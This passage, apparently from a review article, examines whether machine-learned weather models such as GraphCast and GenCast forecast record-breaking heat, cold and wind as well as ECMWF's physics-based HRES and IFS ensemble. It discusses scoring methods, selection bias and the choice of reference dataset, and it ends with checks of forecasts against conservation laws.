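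They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, using forecasts from the public archive WeatherBench 2. Each model's verification reference, the dataset treated as the truth, was the same dataset it started from: ERA5 for the learned models and HRES's own analysis for HRES. This is common practice, and it gives every model an error of zero at the start.

Two details of the set-up slightly favoured the learned models. At 00 and 12 UTC, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after the nominal time, compared with three hours for the HRES analysis. The GraphCast version used for the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, which may have included local precedents for some of the records.

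### Smaller errors overall, larger errors on records

The main score was the root mean square error (RMSE). For forecasts f, true values y and weights w proportional to the area of each cell,

RMSE = √( Σ w(f − y)² / Σ w ).

Squaring makes large misses count for more, and the root returns the result to degrees or metres per second.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. For wind, all three had a lower RMSE than HRES at nearly all lead times. On the record cases alone, however, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time up to ten days. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after the fifth.

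RMSE does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. For that, Zhang and colleagues calculated the bias, which is the weighted average of f − y. The two are related by

RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors.

Every model had a small bias over all cases. On records, the learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and winds that were too weak. This bias made up most of their error. They underpredicted heat records similarly in the tropics and at high latitudes, even though the physical causes of record heat differ between regions.

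The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a value broke the old record. HRES was much less sensitive to this margin. Its error on cold records stayed nearly constant, and it underestimated record heat and wind only slightly more as the margin grew.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data for each place. If forecasts could never exceed that training record, a temperature five degrees above it would be underpredicted by at least five degrees, and each further degree of heat would add a degree of error. With a soft cap, which lets forecasts go somewhat past the record, the error would grow more slowly.

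Blurring would also produce a slope, because it lowers high peaks more than moderate ones, whether or not they break a record. To tell the two explanations apart, one would look for a bend at the record r, with accurate forecasts just below it and growing errors above it. The published plots begin at r, so they can't show whether there is a bend.

The indirect evidence is mixed. HRES outperformed the networks most at short lead times, when little uncertainty remains to be averaged over, which suggests a cap or some other fault besides blurring. But most local records have precedents elsewhere in the world, so a cap at the local maximum would mean that the networks fail to apply what they learned from other places. GraphCast did apply it when forecasting rain in Dubai.

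### Forecasting that a record will fall

A warning service may care more about whether a record will be broken than about the exact temperature. If 100 records occur and a model forecasts 50, of which 40 come true, its precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) is 80% and its recall (the share of actual records that it forecast) is 40%. The learned models forecast too few records, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about as many records as its own analysis contained, and slightly too many for heat at short lead times.

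A model can gain recall at the cost of precision by making all its forecasts more extreme. Zhang and colleagues therefore shifted the forecasts by varying amounts,

scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is that of the model's forecasts for the same place and month. They calculated precision and recall for gains from −1.5 to 1.5. If GraphCast's only fault had been a steady bias towards mild values, a suitable gain would have repaired it. HRES still had higher precision at the same recall, for all three types of record. For more moderate extremes, Lam and colleagues had found GraphCast ahead of HRES on curves of this kind.

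The best balance between the two measures depends on how much it costs to act on a warning. Messori and colleagues describe a study by Olivetti and colleagues that compared HRES and AIFS forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more of the extremes, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES forecasts had more economic value where protection is cheap relative to the damage, and AIFS forecasts had more where it is expensive.

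Zhang and colleagues also coded each forecast and each outcome as 1 if it broke the record and 0 if it did not, then correlated the two. Perfect forecasts would give a correlation of 1. The table gives the results for two-day forecasts in 2020, from the paper's preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025).

| Model | Reference | Heat | Cold | Wind |
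|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | HRES analysis | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast | ERA5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| FuXi | ERA5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GraphCast, operational version | HRES analysis | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Pangu-Weather, operational version | HRES analysis | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

HRES's advantage was modest for heat and large for wind. The three learned models trained on ERA5 agreed with one another more than with the truth, with correlations between them of 0.60 to 0.64 for heat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models share biases from their common training data. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation of a forecast than agreement among independent models would be.

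### Checking the result

HRES had the lower errors on records in both 2018 and 2020, although no FuXi forecasts were available for 2018. The tropical Pacific was moving from its cool phase, La Niña, to its warm phase, El Niño, in 2018 and the other way in 2020, and these phases strongly affect where temperature records fall.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition of a record in several ways:

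- **Time of day.** The main test has few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. The likely reason is that a place usually breaks its heat record near its hottest hour, and at 00 and 12 UTC it is morning or evening there. Many more records appeared in these regions at 06 and 18 UTC, and HRES still did better.
- **Season.** With monthly thresholds, a hot 1 June has to beat the highest value from all of June, including the warmer end of the month. A 31-day window centred on each date avoids this. It gave 90,471 heat and 18,054 cold records for 2020, and the ranking stayed the same.
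- **Repeated counting.** HRES also won at almost all lead times when each grid cell contributed only its largest exceedance per month.

Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, the HRES analysis. These versions of the two machine-learned models are set up to start from ECMWF's operational analysis. HRES again scored best. This is a fairly clean test for heat, because the number of records hardly changed, at 170,136. It is less clean for cold and wind, because the number of cold records tripled to 109,155 and the number of wind records rose sixfold to 338,235.

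Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the finer grid of HRES. The top category on the preprint's maps reaches 750 cold records in one grid cell, in a year with only 732 test times. No place breaks its monthly cold record for most of a year, so many of these records must come from lasting differences between the HRES analysis and ERA5. HRES can reproduce them easily because it produced the analysis. The common reference therefore adds little evidence on cold and wind.

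The operational GraphCast did worse than HRES on the records even though it was fine-tuned on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Novelty can't fully explain this, since the network had already trained on that weather. Rare cases may have had too little influence on a short round of fine-tuning.

If only observed records are scored, a model that added three degrees to every forecast could improve its score on heat records without being penalized for false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid it, Zhang and colleagues ran a last check on cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller error. But this selection leaves out the records that GraphCast missed and the false alarms that only HRES raised. Precision and recall count both, so they address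 the dilemma better.

Zhang and colleagues did not test rain or ensembles. They left out rain because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, called the three learned models an "older generation" in an interview with Tandon (2026) for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The team has since begun testing learned ensembles and suspects they will have similar limits, as Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*.

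### Records examined one at a time

Averages over thousands of grid cells don't show which parts of an event a model gets right. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) examined the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, when the temperature reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's previous record. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES during the three hottest days, using the summer of 2022 as a baseline.

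In the baseline summer of 2022, the learned models generally had smaller errors than HRES. During the heatwave, HRES had smaller errors in forecasts up to 6.5 days ahead. Beyond a week, HRES's errors were up to twice as large as in 2022, and the learned models' errors reached at least three times their 2022 size. Pasche and colleagues caution that these ratios come from a very small sample.

The ranking was less clear at individual places. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did about as well as HRES, and FourCastNet did worst. The learned models did not always underestimate the heat, since some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts made the area of extreme heat too large. When the heat ended in early July, HRES had larger errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

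The same study also covers a cold event, the February 2021 winter storm that caused power cuts across Texas. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast the wind chill near College Station with substantially smaller errors than HRES, while FourCastNet was sometimes wrong by more than 40 °C.

Pasche and colleagues noticed that the largest of these errors fell on particular days for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, regardless of when the forecast started, while HRES's errors depended more on the starting time. This may be because a learned model can't reach an extreme value even at short notice, whereas HRES improves as the event approaches and its signs become clearer in the starting state. But GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were the more accurate models in this storm, so errors tied to particular days don't by themselves mean the forecasts are poor.

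In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered the temperature at Akron, Colorado, by 13.8 °C in ten seconds, according to *A big chill* (Schumacher, Mazurek and colleagues, 2025). Learned models generally predicted when and where the front would arrive more accurately than physics-based ones, but their forecasts did not contain the extreme temperature contrast across it. Part of this failure comes from coarse resolution rather than extrapolation, because a model with grid cells about 28 kilometres wide and six-hour steps can't represent a drop that takes seconds.

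High-resolution physics-based forecasts showed a sharp front, but it was slightly too weak and too slow. As Messori and colleagues note, Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the learned models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, they would mistime a front that moved at an unusual speed.

Forecasts of the July 2021 flood in Henan, China, followed a similar pattern. In Zhengzhou, 201.9 mm of rain fell in one hour, a record for mainland China. GraphCast and FuXi forecast the large-scale conditions behind the storm, including a typhoon offshore and the flow of moist air into the region. GraphCast predicted where the rain would fall better than HRES did and, in forecasts started a few days ahead, also better predicted how it would develop over time. But GraphCast forecast too little total rain, even when started as the storm began, and HRES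 came closer to the observed total.

In these cases the learned models predicted the large-scale weather pattern well but the peak poorly. Difficulty extrapolating could explain this, because large-scale patterns resemble past ones even when the local result is unprecedented. Blurring and coarse grids could explain it equally well, because they also leave the broad pattern intact.

None of the three learned models that Pasche and colleagues tested forecast humidity at the surface. This mattered in the South Asian heatwave of April 2023, when the danger to health came from heat and humidity together. They had to substitute humidity from a higher level, and with that substitute GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the danger over Bangladesh by more than HRES did.

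### How much published evidence there is

To put these results in context, Messori and colleagues searched Web of Science on 30 October 2026 and found 806 entries on machine learning and extreme or record weather. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 73 peer-reviewed studies that compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes, but only a handful of these deal explicitly with records.

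For extremes with precedents in the training data, the review finds that learned models mostly do better on temperature and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to do better on peak intensity. Results for heavy rain are mixed. Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, atmospheric rivers are long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain. Learned models have lower errors in moisture transport at individual grid points, but the rivers in their forecasts are too small and weak.

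The review's conclusion that physics-based models still forecast records better is based on few independent sources. Most of the evidence comes from the global test by Zhang and colleagues, and three of its four authors also worked on the study of the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Nearly all the evaluations of records used single forecasts from models trained to minimize squared error. An exception is a study of the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, in which a learned ensemble called GenEPS had better probabilistic skill than the IFS ensemble, although both ensemble means were too cool in the northeast.

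The review also deliberately leaves out preprints, although Messori and colleagues know of several with conflicting results. In an October 2026 preprint, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues' test compares HRES, which produces one possible course of the weather, with learned models that estimate an average over many.

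## Scoring ensembles and testing whether the comparison was fair

Wessel and colleagues object that the record test compared a conditional mean with a single possible outcome. They argue that selecting only days with extreme outcomes favoured HRES, because an average over many outcomes has to fall short of the most extreme ones.

Their remedy is to compare ensembles instead of single forecasts. Two teams published such comparisons in October 2026, and in both, learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on record heat. The strength of this evidence depends on which forecast qualities improve the scores and which dataset serves as the truth.

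### A perfect forecast that looks too cold

Suppose that the possible temperatures for next Tuesday follow a normal distribution with a mean μ of 38 °C and a standard deviation σ of 2 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 °C, and over many such Tuesdays it is neither too warm nor too cold. Now keep only the days that turned out hotter than a threshold t. Their average temperature is

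E[Y | Y > t] = μ + σ φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (t − μ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature | Error of the perfect mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C too cold |
| Above 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | 3.9 °C too cold |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C too cold |

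The apparent error grows by 0.8 to 0.9 °C with each degree added to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues took growth of this kind as a sign of an implicit cap, but this example has no cap. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for a given starting state, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall of a perfect mean forecast. Real curves pool many places and dates, so they need not follow this rule exactly.

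Selecting cases by their outcome can also make a bad forecast score better than a good one, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the perfect mean forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) similarly argues that merely sorting forecasts into groups by outcome biases the evaluation.

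However, the arithmetic also limits the objection. This kind of selection rewards a consistent bias towards extremes, which a single simulated outcome need not have. Suppose HRES were a random draw from the distribution in the example. On days above 40 °C, its forecasts would still average 38 °C, the same as the mean forecast, because a random draw contains no advance information about which outcome will occur. Its RMSE would be larger, 3.8 °C instead of 3.2 °C, because its own scatter adds to the error. The draw would, however, exceed 40 °C on 16% of days, which is the right frequency, while the mean forecast never would. The difference between a mean forecast and a single simulated outcome can therefore explain why learned models forecast too few records, but it can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred.

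Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the mean of its own IFS ensemble in more than 80% of heat records in 2022, and often among the warmest fifth of the members. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which does not shrink towards the mean. But a member drawn at random from the ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time, even on record days. HRES must either have contained more information about the outcome than a random member, or have shared a persistent offset with the reference, which was its own analysis.

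Zhang and colleagues warn against judging models only by their error on observed records. They also compared HRES with the operational GraphCast on records that both models forecast, a test that in principle puts HRES at a disadvantage. When forecasts determine which cases are selected, a true conditional mean is right on average, while a random draw that happens to exceed the record tends to overshoot. If the only difference between the models had been that GraphCast forecast a conditional mean and HRES a random draw, GraphCast would have had the smaller error. HRES had the smaller error, though on a much smaller set of cases. Either HRES had better information about the weather, or scoring both models against HRES's own analysis gave it an advantage.

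### Scores that count the days without a record

An ensemble yields a probability directly. If 8 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability p is 16%. The Brier score compares p with the outcome o, which is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it stood:

BS = (p − o)².

Lower Brier scores are better. In the example, the true probability of exceeding 40 °C is 16%. A forecaster who gives that probability scores 0.71 on a day that exceeds 40 °C and 0.025 on a day that doesn't, or 0.13 on average. A forecaster who always says 100% scores 0 on the hot days and 1 on the others, or 0.84 on average. If only the hot days are counted, the second forecaster gets the best possible score, so the Brier score is a proper score only if days without record heat are counted too.

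The Brier score ignores how far a value exceeds the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes this into account by adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and y is the outcome. The term in braces is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The CRPS is in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind. For a single forecast, the last term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

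To concentrate on records, the threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at the old record r:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ᵣ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This is equivalent to replacing every forecast value and outcome below r with r before scoring, so it makes no difference whether a mild day was forecast as 25 °C or 30 °C. Any probability the forecast places above r still adds to the score when no record occurs. With r at 40 °C, the true forecast in the example scores 2.7 °C on a day that reaches 43 °C and 0.014 °C on every day that stays below 40 °C. When records are rare, the small scores from days without one can make up much of the total.

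Both October studies also corrected for ensemble size, because a small ensemble estimates probabilities less precisely than a large one. For an ensemble of M members, the correction subtracts p(1 − p)/(M − 1) from the Brier score, where p is the fraction of members that predict the event.

### What single forecasts still reveal

Statisticians can also attach probabilities to single forecasts. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this for 2020 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Their method fits a distribution to the outcomes that followed forecasts of each size, and requires that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. This removes any steady bias, including the tendency of averaged forecasts to be too mild. The comparison then depends on how well the forecasts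 rank the days from less to more extreme.

When both models were scored against ERA5, GraphCast had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, pressure and rain at every lead time from one to ten days. GraphCast's forecast values were not extreme enough, but they contained more usable information about records than those of HRES.

Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same year they scored, so the result measures potential rather than actual performance. A forecaster would have to fit them to earlier years. Because the method gives probability only to values that occurred in those years, it would put the chance of a new record at zero, whichever model supplied the forecast. In a test that used earlier years, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held at the 99th percentile, which is well short of a record. All of these comparisons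 also used a 1.5-degree grid, which removes local detail.

### Learned ensembles in the heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts that were probabilistic from the start. They compared the 50-member IFS ensemble with the 64-member WeatherNext 2 ensemble and the 56-member ensemble from the operational version of GenCast. The test covered temperature over land in 2022, on a 0.25-degree grid and up to five days ahead. All the ensembles started from ECMWF's operational analyses and were scored against the HRES analysis. The records came from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but each hour of the day had its own threshold, so unusually warm nights also counted.

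Weather services rarely issue raw ensemble output, so the comparison included a statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble. For each grid cell and lead time, the correction uses forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's mean and spread, then draws new members from a normal distribution.

| Ensemble | Brier score for records, improvement on raw IFS at 72 hours | Records above every member, 12 to 120 hours | Records observed per record expected, at 72 hours |
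|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles beat the raw IFS ensemble at all lead times and in all regions. For records at a lead time of 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's improvement was 31–32% over Asia but only 9–12% over Australia and the southern extratropics, where GenCast's was 1–2%.

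In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London was hotter on 19 July than every member of the IFS ensembles started 36 and 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles, GenCast in particular, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. Their forecasts for Brussels were too hot at first, but the error was corrected as the day approached. The IFS ensemble was too cool for Brussels at every lead time shown.

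Even a perfect ensemble can have every member below a record, because this count also selects cases by outcome. In the example with a mean of 38 °C, all members of a perfect 50-member ensemble would be below the outcome on 12% of the days above 40 °C. With 64 members, the figure would be 10%. WeatherNext 2's 9–17% could therefore be close to the best possible. The difference in ensemble size explains very little of the gap between WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble, which has 39–45%.

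A simple adjustment based on two past years reduced the IFS ensemble's misses to the level of WeatherNext 2's. Most of the raw ensemble's misses therefore came from a consistent fault, in that its members were too close together, mainly on the warm side. They are not evidence that physics-based models can't reach record temperatures. The adjustment also closed more than half of the gap in the Brier score, leaving WeatherNext 2 about 12% ahead of the corrected ensemble. A better correction might narrow the gap further, since the study's correction produced forecasts of about 40% more records than occurred.

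Measurements from 5,778 weather stations give a result in the same direction. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. But in each learned ensemble, 50–52% of the station records were still higher than every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% in the IFS ensemble. A grid cell averages over hills, coasts and towns, so none of the raw ensembles reliably predicts the peak at a particular station.

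### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested 2022 but asked how the comparison changes as a record is broken by more. They set thresholds at

u(k) = r + k s,

where r is the highest ERA5 value for that place and month from 1979 to 2021 and s is the standard deviation of the monthly maximum from year to year. At k = 0 the threshold is the old record, and at k = 2 it is two standard deviations higher. For cold records the signs are reversed. They compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast called GenCast-mini, and two research models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. The test used a 1.5-degree grid, lead times from two to ten days, and ERA5 as the main reference.

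At the old record, all four learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at every lead time. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% lower than the IFS ensemble's for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. By day ten, it was 2–10% and 9–17% lower. For wind, three of the models scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble at two days, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days and k = 2, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the IFS ensemble on both scores.

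For heat, the advantage at two days grew with depth, to 55–62% at k = 2. This may be weaker evidence that the models can extrapolate than it appears, because the average scores also include cases that did not break the threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues separated the contributions of cases that broke it and cases that did not. At k = 0, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from cases without a record. On the records, it did no better than the IFS ensemble, and its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. For the other three models, cases without a record accounted for 54–58% of the gain.

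Avoiding false alarms is a skill that benefits a warning service, but it is a different skill from forecasting a record that does occur. The gap between the two scores is larger at k = 2, where WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was 61% better than the IFS ensemble's, while its ordinary CRPS on the observed cases was 18% worse. There were only 28 such cases, each of them one grid cell at one time, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble forecast heat this far beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. The growing advantage for heat therefore depends heavily on the physics-based ensemble's false alarms.

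Cold records provide better evidence of skill on extremes that happened. In the 203 cases at k = 2, which were well beyond the local record, the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2 did clearly better than the IFS ensemble, although these cases overlap too. Its average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble.

### Changing the reference

The two studies seem to contradict each other about the IFS ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many extreme ones. Part of the difference may come from how extreme the thresholds were, but the studies also used different reference data. The 2022 HRES analysis used a newer version of the IFS than ERA5 and a grid of about 9 kilometres instead of 31. The analysis's monthly maxima were about one standard deviation cooler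 than those of ERA5 over tropical land and about one standard deviation warmer over tropical oceans.

Offsets between datasets that hardly affect an average score can decide whether a value counts as a record. Using thresholds from ERA5, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. A forecast of a record that appears in only one dataset counts as a hit when scored against that dataset and as a false alarm when scored against the other.

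The ensembles' rankings depend on the reference dataset. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the operational learned ensembles lost their clear lead. Their Brier scores for records were better than those of the IFS ensemble at 12 UTC but worse at 00 UTC. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but ranked last against the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same dependence. With the HRES analysis as the reference, the three models that started from ERA5 mostly lost to the IFS ensemble at the old heat record, though most of them regained an advantage farther beyond the record.

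Wessel and colleagues consider the HRES analysis more reliable because it has finer resolution and uses more observations, and the station results support this view. They also estimated what the Brier scores would be if one dataset were true and the other misclassified some cases at random. The learned ensembles scored better whichever dataset was assumed to be true. This estimate is weaker evidence than the station test, because the corrected score is no longer proper and becomes unreliable at the highest thresholds.

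The choice of reference dataset also affects the original test on single forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 on their coarser grid. They used the same ERA5 records from 1979 to 2019 throughout and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts, in °C for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Cold, against ERA5 | Cold, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
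|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, every learned model beats HRES when scored against ERA5 but loses to it when scored against the HRES analysis. The main test by Zhang and colleagues scored each model against the dataset it started from, so for heat it compared 0.87 for HRES with 1.42 for GraphCast.

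That pairing also protected HRES from the effect of selection, because the cases were extreme in ERA5 but not necessarily in the HRES analysis. HRES's error against its own analysis was slightly lower on these heat records than its 0.96 °C error over all cases. GraphCast's error against ERA5 rose from 0.98 °C over all cases to 1.42 °C on the records. This protection from selection may also partly explain why HRES's errors grew so little with the size of the record in the original test.

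The reversal remains when cases are selected by forecast rather than by outcome. In 1,716 cases, HRES and GraphCast both forecast a heat record two days ahead. GraphCast's error was smaller against ERA5 (1.07 °C compared with 1.31 °C), and HRES's was smaller against the HRES analysis (0.90 °C compared with 1.09 °C). The check by Zhang and colleagues on jointly forecast records is therefore less decisive than it appears, because they used only the HRES analysis. The rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues does not fully answer that check, however, because they used the version of GraphCast that starts from ERA5, while Zhang and colleagues used the operational version.

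For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records, whether measured against ERA5 or the HRES analysis. This is the most robust part of the original result, though selecting cases by observed records may have contributed to it. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records two days ahead, while ERA5 contained 2,676 and GraphCast forecast 1,210. HRES was biased towards strong winds relative to ERA5, and testing on observed extremes favours that bias. Only 25% of its forecast wind records occurred in ERA5, compared with 62% of GraphCast's. Where both models forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, and the two were almost equal against the HRES analysis.

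### What the record test still supports

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from October 2026, is the closest thing to a reply from the team behind the original test. Zhongwei Zhang, the test's first author, wrote it with three statisticians who had worked on the recalibrated forecasts. It compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora for 2022. All four models started from the same analysis and were scored against it.

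HRES again tended to do best when scored only on observed records. It did worst at longer lead times on a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. After recalibration, it led at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms, so the ranking depended on how each score weighted the two.

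The threshold-weighted squared error can also penalize errors of the same size differently. If the forecast is 2 °C below the record and the outcome 2 °C above it, the penalty is 4. If the forecast is 2 °C above and the outcome 2 °C below, the penalty is 12. Biegert and colleagues note that this can encourage milder forecasts. They attribute the differences between the models mainly to miscalibration, meaning that the forecast values are systematically too mild or too extreme, rather than to how well the models distinguish record days from others. Statistical correction can reduce miscalibration, but there are few past records from which to learn the correction.

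Learned ensembles gave better probabilities for temperature records in 2022 than the leading physics-based ensemble did under most of the conditions tested, and the station data support this for heat. These results contradict the broad claim that learned models fail once a value passes the local record.

The original finding still matters to anyone who uses a single forecast without adjusting it. Even if the model was trained to produce a conditional mean, a service that warns only when that mean passes a threshold will warn too rarely. In the 2022 comparison, HRES also kept its short-range lead after recalibration and against a common reference, so the difference between an average and a single outcome does not explain all of that lead.

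The ensemble results also do not show that learned models can forecast events with no precedent anywhere. The records in all these studies are local, so the models could have forecast them through translocation, and their success does not contradict FourCastNet's failure on withheld cyclones. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and leave open whether learned models can forecast tropical cyclones and extreme rain beyond the historical record.

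*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with the IFS ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than the IFS ensemble to the places where the storm actually went. GenCast did so for 78%. But both models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

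Chalumeau and colleagues point to the training data to explain this shortfall. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the learned models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the HRES analysis. Averaging over possible outcomes can't be the main cause, because the researchers took the strongest wind within each ensemble member before averaging.

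## Checking forecasts against conservation laws and force balances

The scores described so far compare a forecast with what happened, so nobody can calculate them until the event is over. Checking a forecast against physical laws doesn't require knowing the outcome. Mass is still conserved during a record heatwave, and the winds around a cyclone stronger than any on record must still fit its pressure field. A purely learned emulator contains no equations that enforce these laws, so it can only have learned them from its training data. If a forecast badly violates them, it is immediately suspect. Compliance is harder to interpret, partly because of the formulas used in the checks.

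### Mass, water and energy

The pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above each square metre, so dividing it by g, the acceleration due to gravity, gives the mass of that air. Evaporation and rain change the amount of water vapour, but nothing adds or removes a noticeable amount of dry air within days. The check therefore subtracts the vapour and sums the rest over the globe:

M_d = Σ A (p_s/g − W), with W = (1/g) ∫ q dp.

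A is the area of a grid cell, and p_s is the pressure at the ground. W is the mass of water vapour above a square metre, and q is the specific humidity, the fraction of the air's mass that is water vapour. M_d should stay constant throughout a forecast.

A drift of 1 hPa in global mean surface pressure means a gain or loss of 5.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of air. One hectopascal is 100 pascals, and dividing by gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s², gives 10.2 kilograms of air per square metre. The Earth's surface covers 4π(6.371 × 10⁶ m)², or 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and multiplying the two gives the total. The mean surface pressure is about 985 hPa, so this is about 0.1% of the atmosphere.

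The total mass of water vapour, M_w = Σ A W, does change. It grows with global evaporation E and shrinks with global precipitation P:

dM_w/dt = E − P.

Closing this budget requires all three quantities, but many learned models do not forecast evaporation. A weaker check compares the trend in M_w with the trend in a reference such as ERA5.

The total energy of the atmosphere is

𝓔 = (1/g) Σ A ∫ (c_p T + Φ_s + L_v q + ½(u² + v²)) dp.

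The first term, heat capacity times temperature, covers the air's heat and its potential energy from its height above the ground. Φ_s adds the potential energy due to the height of the ground. L_v q is the heat that vapour releases when it condenses, and the last term is the kinetic energy of the eastward wind u and the northward wind v. Sunlight, outgoing radiation and heat from the surface all change 𝓔, so this check also needs a reference trend.

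### Forces that nearly cancel

Away from the equator and above the air slowed by friction with the ground, two horizontal forces nearly cancel. One pushes air towards low pressure. The other, the Coriolis force, comes from the Earth's rotation and turns moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. Exact cancellation defines the geostrophic wind,

v_g = (1/f) k × ∇Φ, with f = 2Ω sin φ.

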